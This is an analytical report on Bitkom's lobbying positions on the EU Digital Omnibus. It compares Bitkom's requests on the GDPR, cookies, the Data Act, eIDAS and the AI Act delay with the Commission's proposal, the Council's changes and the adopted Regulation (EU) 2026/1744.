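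The conflict is plausible, but Bitkom described the duty too broadly in saying that companies must disclose their cost structures without limits. The paragraph requires only "sufficient detail", and under Article 8(5) companies need not provide more than is necessary to verify compliance. Deleting the paragraph would hurt small buyers most, because companies may generally charge them no more than the cost of making the data available, and they cannot check this without some figures. Elsewhere in the annex, Bitkom asked the EU to clarify that competition law takes precedence over the Data Act. That would have dealt with the carmaker's dilemma without removing the buyer's right to an explanation.

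Before selling a connected product, a shop must tell the buyer what data the product generates and how to access them. Bitkom wanted to let companies combine this information with other notices and provide it only in English. This would save translation costs, but a German buyer might not understand what data a washing machine records.

### Personal data in the Data Act

Bitkom wanted the Data Act itself to provide a legal basis for manufacturers to share personal data from connected products, which often record personal and technical data together. When a delivery company leases vans, for example, the company is the "user" with a right to the data, but the GDPR protects the drivers whose routes the vans record. The Data Act lets the manufacturer give the company the drivers' data only if the GDPR provides a legal basis.

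It also proposed that mixed datasets should no longer count as personal data if companies had pseudonymised them to a recognised standard, for instance by replacing the drivers' names with codes. Unauthorised third parties would also have to be unable to identify anyone. The test would not depend on whether the company holding the key to the codes could identify the drivers. If the dataset stopped being personal data for that company too, the drivers could lose their GDPR rights against the organisation best able to identify them.

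### Reopening the GDPR

Bitkom asked for "targeted amendments" to the GDPR, mainly because newer laws and the ePrivacy Directive depend on its concepts. In the privacy chapter, Bitkom proposed only one specific addition, a new cookie rule, and otherwise called for proportionate documentation and more focus on high-risk processing. Its more far-reaching proposals are in the annex.

epicenter.works opposed any dilution of the GDPR. It recalled that revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency had shaped the law, and suspected American pressure behind the new attempts to weaken it. The submission offers little evidence of such pressure. Nor does it discuss particular conflicts between the GDPR and newer laws, where Bitkom's case is strongest.

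Bitkom supported its case with figures from its own surveys. According to the paper, 94 percent of German companies describe the effort of data protection as high, 63 percent say it has grown over the past year and 70 percent say data protection slows digital innovation. According to Bitkom's *Datenschutz* (2024), these figures come from a telephone survey of 605 companies with at least 20 employees in the summer of 2024, and the 70 percent figure comes from a question about digitalisation in Germany. Bitkom reported that the share describing the effort as high had reached 97 percent by 2025.

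Bitkom's October paper left out other results from the 2024 survey. Seventy percent said the GDPR had improved data security in their company, and 62 percent thought German companies overdo data protection for fear of breaking the law. Some of the burden therefore comes from caution, which clearer guidance might reduce without amending the GDPR. But 63 percent wanted the GDPR loosened, which supports Bitkom's general direction.

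### Cookies without consent

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a website stores or reads information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Bitkom wanted to replace this article with a risk-based rule in the GDPR. Companies could then rely on legitimate interest for "essential, low-risk activities". This legal basis allows processing without consent if the company has a good reason and the person's interests do not outweigh it, though the person can object afterwards.

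National authorities disagree on whether a newspaper needs consent to collect simple statistics, such as how many people read each article, so the same website may need a consent banner in one country but not in another. Under Bitkom's rule, the newspaper would itself weigh its interests against those of its readers, and could count readers without asking them. This seems reasonable for anonymous totals, but Bitkom did not define "low-risk", so an advertising company might claim that its tracking qualifies. Users would have to find out about the tracking before they could object.

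Bitkom reported from its own survey of 1,013 internet users aged 16 and over that 76 percent find cookie banners annoying and 68 percent do not want to deal with them. The answers show that the banners are unpopular, but people who dislike them may want less tracking, not just fewer questions. In the same survey, 34 percent considered cookie settings important and 31 percent said they did not understand them.

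Bitkom also wanted to move the remaining parts of the ePrivacy Directive, above all the confidentiality of communications, into a uniform European framework. It regarded separate rules for the sector as unnecessary because the GDPR already covers personal data. epicenter.works instead wanted to replace the outdated directive with a new ePrivacy Regulation that offered stronger protection. Lawmakers had originally planned such a regulation as a companion to the GDPR, and epicenter.works blamed industry lobbying for its failure. The GDPR alone would leave a gap, because the ePrivacy rule also protects non-personal information on a device.

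Bitkom proposed a single European mechanism for interpretation and enforcement to end the differences between countries. This would involve either a stronger role for the Commission or a new central body. A central body would be safer, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and the Commission also pursues industrial policy.

### Personal data for AI

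In the annex, Bitkom asked for a uniform legal basis that would let companies train AI on personal data they already hold without obtaining new consent each time. The GDPR generally limits companies to using personal data for the purpose they collected it for, and Bitkom complained that the legality of reuse depends too much on the individual case. A bank, for example, may hold years of customer messages that could train a better chatbot, but asking every former customer for permission would hardly be practical.

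Bitkom suggested conditions such as pseudonymisation, risk assessments and a "legitimate, public-interest, or clearly defined purpose". Its examples were research and medical diagnosis, but because of the "or", the wording would cover any clearly defined purpose, including that of the bank's chatbot. Bitkom did not propose a right for customers to opt out, which would have been a sensible way to offset dropping consent.

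Bitkom also asked for a wider exception allowing the use of sensitive data against bias. It argued that AI outside the high-risk category can discriminate too, and that testing for this exposes developers to liability under the GDPR. Under the wider exception, a developer could use data on ethnic origin to check whether a general chatbot gives some groups worse advice. That test is worthwhile, but far more companies would be able to collect such data, so Bitkom's proposed safeguards, including binding impact assessments, would matter more than under the existing exception.

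### An identity record for organisations

On digital identity, Bitkom mostly wanted to keep the existing law. It asked that the eIDAS Regulation and its detailed implementing rules remain the single reference for electronic identification, and that new services build on the trust services the regulation already covers. Bitkom was concerned that the planned European Business Wallet, a digital wallet for organisations, could create a second set of rules.

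Bitkom's one new request was a common EU record called Legal Person Identification Data. Companies usually appear in a commercial register, but in countries without a unified register, universities, churches and public authorities often lack a clear basis for proving their legal identity online. If a university wants to sign a research contract with a foreign company, the company needs to know that the university exists and that the person signing is authorised to represent it. Bitkom wanted minimum criteria that would also cover organisations missing from national registers. It did not specify what the record should contain or who should issue it.

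epicenter.works also wanted to leave eIDAS alone, for different reasons. It feared that reopening the law would delay the wallets for citizens, which member states had to offer by the end of 2026, and weaken their privacy safeguards. Its main concern was the rule that companies must register which data they intend to request from a wallet. Without this check, it argued, people would click "yes" to excessive requests as they do with cookie banners. Bitkom did not ask to abolish the registration.

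Bitkom and epicenter.works could disagree over the business wallet. epicenter.works wanted to limit it to dealings between businesses or with government and to exclude natural persons protected by the GDPR. Bitkom's proposed record is for organisations, but it is also meant to help prove who may sign for them, and those signatories are natural persons. A workable system would need to include some of their personal data, even if it excluded consumers.

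## From the November 2025 proposal to December 2026: Bitkom's reaction and what became law

### What the Commission proposed

The package of 19 November 2025 proposed changes to both the GDPR and the Data Act, which Bitkom had feared the Commission would leave out. It also proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk requirements until standards or other compliance tools were available. Once the Commission confirmed that they were, companies would have six months to comply for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for products under Section A of Annex I. Even if the tools were late, the requirements would apply from December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

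The data omnibus took up many subjects of Bitkom's October paper. The Commission wanted to:

- treat information as personal data only for a company that can realistically identify the person
- let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest
- allow some cookies without consent, and let people set their tracking preferences once, for example in their browser
- let companies refuse requests for access to personal data, or charge for them, if the person is pursuing aims unrelated to data protection
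- require companies to tell the authority about a data breach only if it poses a high risk to people
- create a single entry point at ENISA for incident reports under NIS2, the GDPR and other laws
- merge three older data laws into the Data Act and give manufacturers more grounds to protect trade secrets

The new definition of personal data did not go as far as Bitkom's October request. Coded data about van drivers would still be personal for the company holding the key, though perhaps not for a recipient without it.

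### Bitkom's first reaction

In a press release the same day, Bitkom called the package "not sufficient" ("nicht ausreichend") to clear Europe's regulatory jungle. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, acknowledged "some relief" for companies but described many of the changes as cosmetic. On the AI Act, he said it was still unresolved how the rules could be adapted to individual sectors such as manufacturing, health care and finance. He did not mention the delay, although it had been Bitkom's first request on the AI Act in October.

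Wintergerst also called for a fundamental overhaul of the GDPR, which went beyond the "targeted amendments" of the October paper. By February, Bitkom was praising the Commission for solving specific problems without reopening the whole regulation. On its publication page for the February paper, Bitkom called the proposal "an important step in the right direction" but said it was not ambitious enough.

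The November press release linked to a position paper, probably the October one, since Bitkom's detailed response to the published proposal dates from February 2026. Bitkom must have drafted parts of that response earlier, because one passage describes 2 August 2026 as about seven months away.

### The February 2026 paper

Bitkom welcomed several changes to the AI Act, including less registration, guidance in place of a compulsory template for monitoring plans, and an EU-level testing sandbox. But it considered the delay too short and too uncertain. Companies might have only six months between the completion of the standards and the start of the requirements, while Bitkom expected a single standard to take at least 12 months to apply. Companies also could not plan around a date that depended on a later Commission decision. Bitkom therefore repeated its request for 24 months, now explicitly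 as a fixed period.

Bitkom also feared that the delay would come too late. EU laws had taken an average of 20 months to negotiate in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, and the original requirements were due to apply in August 2026. Bitkom asked Parliament and the Council to split the new dates from the rest of the AI Omnibus and pass them through Parliament's urgent procedure. This was sensible because companies would otherwise have had to prepare for a deadline that was widely expected to change.

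Bitkom hardened its position on the fundamental rights impact assessment. In October it had wanted to replace the assessment with an "enhanced" data protection impact assessment. Now it asked the EU to delete Article 27 and no longer mentioned any enhancement. Deployers would still have had to assess data protection risks under the GDPR, but they would not have had to add the questions about fundamental rights that the GDPR assessment lacks. Bitkom also repeated its mistaken claim that providers must carry out the fundamental rights assessment.

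Bitkom also made a new request to exclude organisational tasks in health care, such as allocating hospital beds, from the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. But its draft wording would also have excluded "the granting" of public benefits and services, the decision that affects people most.

In the cybersecurity chapter, Bitkom supported the single entry point but objected that it would leave the different deadlines, thresholds and forms in place. The camera maker from the earlier example could have reported the disruption and the stolen videos through one portal, but would still have had to work out which laws applied and when each report was due. Its report under the Cyber Resilience Act might have gone through a separate platform, because the proposal only allowed ENISA to align the two systems. Bitkom wanted one system for all these reports, the option to report in English, and more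 money and staff for ENISA. Its objection about deadlines was fair, but its own model did not align them either.

On the Data Act, Bitkom welcomed the stronger protection of trade secrets but again asked for the removal of the duty to notify authorities of refusals to share data. It also warned that manufacturers might refuse data to EU-based companies merely because they had foreign owners. This concern matters to Bitkom because it has American members, but a foreign company's European subsidiary can also be a legitimate customer.

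Bitkom's most far-reaching new request on the Data Act would have let manufacturers use non-personal data from connected products on the basis of their own legitimate interests, without the contract with the user that they now need. The maker of a packaging machine could have used a factory's operating data to develop new products without the factory's agreement, unless the factory's interests outweighed the manufacturer's. Bitkom's proposal would have kept the existing ban on using the data to undermine the user's commercial position.

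### How the AI Omnibus became law

The Council dropped the link to standards in March 2026, when it adopted a negotiating position with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* records. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The presidents of the two institutions signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the requirements for Annex III high-risk systems would have applied.

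Lawmakers dealt with the proposal in under eight months without splitting it. But the margin was narrow, so Bitkom had reason to worry about the timetable.

The table compares Bitkom's main requests with the proposal and with the legal text on EUR-Lex. The requests date from October 2025 unless marked otherwise.

| Bitkom's request | Proposal of November 2025 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|
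| Delay of at least 24 months, to August 2028 (Annex III) and August 2029 (Annex I) | Dates tied to standards, at the latest December 2027 and August 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months (Article 113) |
| Section B treatment for all Annex I products | No change to the two sections | Machinery moves to Section B; the Commission may limit duplicate requirements for other products (Annex I, Article 2(13)) |
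| Maximum harmonisation | Not included | Not included |
| Removal of cars from Annex I | Cars stay in Section B | Cars stay in Section B |
| Protection for existing models, not just individual units | Included in a recital | Included in a recital (recital 39) |
| Waiver for systems in development before August 2024 | Not included | Not included |
| Data protection assessment in place of the fundamental rights assessment; deletion of Article 27 (February 2026) | No change | Assessment stays, but deployers may reuse parts of the data protection assessment (Article 27(4)) |
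| Sensitive data against bias: looser test, no automatic deletion, use beyond high-risk systems | Use beyond high-risk systems | Use beyond high-risk systems, but "strictly necessary" and deletion stay (Article 4a) |
| Presumption of conformity after a sandbox | Not included | Not included |
| Deletion of Article 72(3) on monitoring plans | Guidance in place of a compulsory template | Plan stays, with guidance and a voluntary template |
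| Deletion of Article 82 on compliant systems that pose a risk | No change | No change |
| 12 more months for transparency duties, for providers and deployers (February 2026) | Six months for some providers | Four months for some providers (Article 111(4)) |

The fixed dates gave companies the longest delay possible under the Commission's proposal and let them plan for it. If all the standards had been ready at the end of 2026, as Bitkom once hoped, companies would have had 11 months for Annex III and 19 for Annex I. Most standards are still in development, so companies will have less time than that. Bitkom's argument that they need longer to apply the standards therefore remains relevant, especially for Annex III.

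The rule on older products extends the benefit of the delay beyond the new dates. According to Recital 39, a company that has sold one unit of a model before the requirements apply may go on selling that model until it significantly changes the design. The cut-off has moved with the new dates, so a hospital scanner that first goes on sale in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. In February, Bitkom had asked lawmakers to put this explanation into Article 111 itself, but they left it in the recital. This gives companies less certainty, because a recital is part of a law's introduction and helps courts interpret the law, but does not itself create rights or duties.

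### Machinery and other products

The rules on machinery came closest to the structural change Bitkom wanted. A manufacturer of robot arms, for example, will follow the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, the manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Until machinery standards for AI exist, the manufacturer may use those written for the AI Act.

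Unlike Bitkom, lawmakers set a deadline for this step. The new machinery rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

Medical devices, radio equipment, toys and the other products in Section A stay there, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because product law already protects people equally well. Depending on what the Commission decides, the maker of tumour-detection software might then have to meet only one set of risk management rules. In December 2025, the Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate reform of medical device law.

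Manufacturers also gained some smaller clarifications. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Needing an outside assessment solely because of radio interference does not make a product high-risk. Companies may still assess a product themselves, using harmonised standards, where product law allows it. These changes answer much of Bitkom's June 2025 complaint that people were reading the rules on radio equipment and toys too broadly.

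On other points, lawmakers gave companies less than the Commission had proposed. Providers who decide that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk must still register it, though with less information. The extra time to mark AI-generated content ended on 2 December 2026, two months earlier than proposed, and covered only systems on the market before August. Bitkom also did not get an exemption for companies that share AI within a corporate group, since the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" are unchanged in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

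On 7 May 2026, the day of the deal, Bitkom management board member Susanne Dehmel called the agreement a good signal for industrial AI. She welcomed the "urgently needed" delay and said the compromise avoided duplicate tests and paperwork, but that it fell short of what was possible and necessary. She wanted lawmakers to extend the approach taken for machinery to medical devices and radio equipment, and to give deployers of generative AI more time to meet transparency duties. She did not repeat the demands for a 24-month delay or the deletion of Article 27.

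### The data omnibus in the Council

While the AI Omnibus moved quickly, member states resisted the changes to the GDPR. EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) shows that the Council's early draft replaced the new definition of personal data with a recital on the subject. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*, the compromise removed all substance from the proposal.

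In March 2026, Bitkom responded with a short paper for member states, *Delivering Genuine Relief for Businesses*. Bitkom urged them not to weaken the proposal and insisted that the new definition belonged in the GDPR itself. It also opposed leaving the details to the European Data Protection Board, the body of national data protection authorities, which it called part of the law's complexity. Putting the definition in binding text would give companies more certainty than putting it in a recital. But a company could misjudge whether it can identify people, and those people might then lose their rights without knowing it.

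In the same paper, Bitkom asked for the rule on browser signals to be deleted. It argued that a general setting cannot express informed and specific consent, that the rule would in effect ban services funded by advertising, and that a few browser makers would control access to data. The concern about browser makers is reasonable. But in October, Bitkom had cited the unpopularity of cookie banners as a reason for reform, and browser signals would have removed many of those banners. Bitkom proposed instead that companies be allowed to measure audiences, prevent fraud and show contextual advertising without asking for consent.

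At the end of its Council presidency in the summer, Cyprus took the text off the agenda of the member states' ambassadors and left it to Ireland, the next holder of the presidency, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. The Council of the EU did not announce a position until 21 October, in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's (2026) report for the news site netzpolitik.org, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI Training, Less Data Protection").

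Bitkom lost on the definition of personal data, which the Council wants to keep. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council added standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl expects the European Data Protection Board to provide guidance on them, a role Bitkom had opposed giving the board.

The result on AI training is much closer to what Bitkom wanted. Companies could rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it. The bank from the earlier example could use old customer messages to train its chatbot if its interests outweighed those of its customers. People would keep the right to object, but it would help only those who knew about the training.

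The Council rejected browser signals for cookie consent, as Bitkom had asked. It kept the ePrivacy rules but added purposes that need no consent, such as measuring audiences and keeping devices secure. A newspaper could count its readers without a consent banner, for example. Bitkom had wanted a broader rule based on legitimate interest. A website could not ask again for four months after someone accepted or refused cookies, whereas the Commission's browser setting would have prevented repeat requests for at least six months.

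### Access requests and the state of play in Parliament

Bitkom's complaint about access requests is harder to judge. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for the data it holds about them. In February, Bitkom asked that people have to explain the purpose of their request if the company demands it. In March it made a milder request, for a lighter burden of proof on companies that refuse access, and said people were "weaponising" the right to force settlements or prepare claims for damages.

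Some requests are plainly abusive, such as when someone offers to withdraw one for money. But Bitkom gave no figures on how common this is, and its February paper names employment disputes as a typical setting. An employee who suspects unpaid overtime may need the employer's records of working hours to prove it. That employee is preparing a claim and also checking whether the employer's data are accurate, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence. A rule against paid withdrawals would stop the clearest abuse without requiring employees to reveal their plans to their employer.

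Trade unions, consumer organisations and civil society groups oppose the package, according to Rudl. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the package for lacking a full impact assessment and relying on one-sided savings estimates. It also warns that looser rules could strengthen the foreign companies that dominate digital markets, which is a serious objection to Bitkom's claim that the reform would make Europe more independent.

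Parliament has not yet adopted its position. Its committees on industry and civil liberties are leading the work, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl reported that Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. Until those negotiations finish, the existing rules on personal data, cookies and incident reports continue to apply.

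### How much influence Bitkom had

Without records of Bitkom's meetings with the Commission on the omnibus, the evidence on its influence is mainly the similarity between texts and the order of events. The proposal came only five weeks after the call for evidence closed, so the October paper is unlikely to have prompted the main decisions, though Bitkom had made several of the same requests in June. Recital 2 of the adopted law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives "consultations of stakeholders" as one reason for the changes but doesn't name any stakeholders.

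*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares eight major changes in the proposal with what large technology companies wanted. Seven closely matched the positions of these companies and their lobby groups, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). This is good evidence that the proposal suited the industry, but it doesn't show which organisation persuaded the Commission, or whether officials had reached the same view themselves.

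Bitkom's contribution is especially hard to isolate because the industry federation BDI, the chambers of commerce association DIHK and the German government sought similar changes. The Commission could also see without lobbying that late standards were a problem. The extension of the bias exception and the protection of existing models match Bitkom's October requests more closely, but other companies had the same interest in both.

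Bitkom's influence is hard to establish in the dispute over browser signals. Bitkom opposed them in March, Germany and France opposed them in the Council, and the Council rejected them. Bitkom had lobbied the German government on the omnibus, so it could have influenced Germany's opposition. But Rudl attributes the two governments' opposition to fears for the European economy, which they could have formed without Bitkom. Although the Council had rejected the signals, Germany then voted against the Council's position, partly because it wanted the Commission to assess the effects first.
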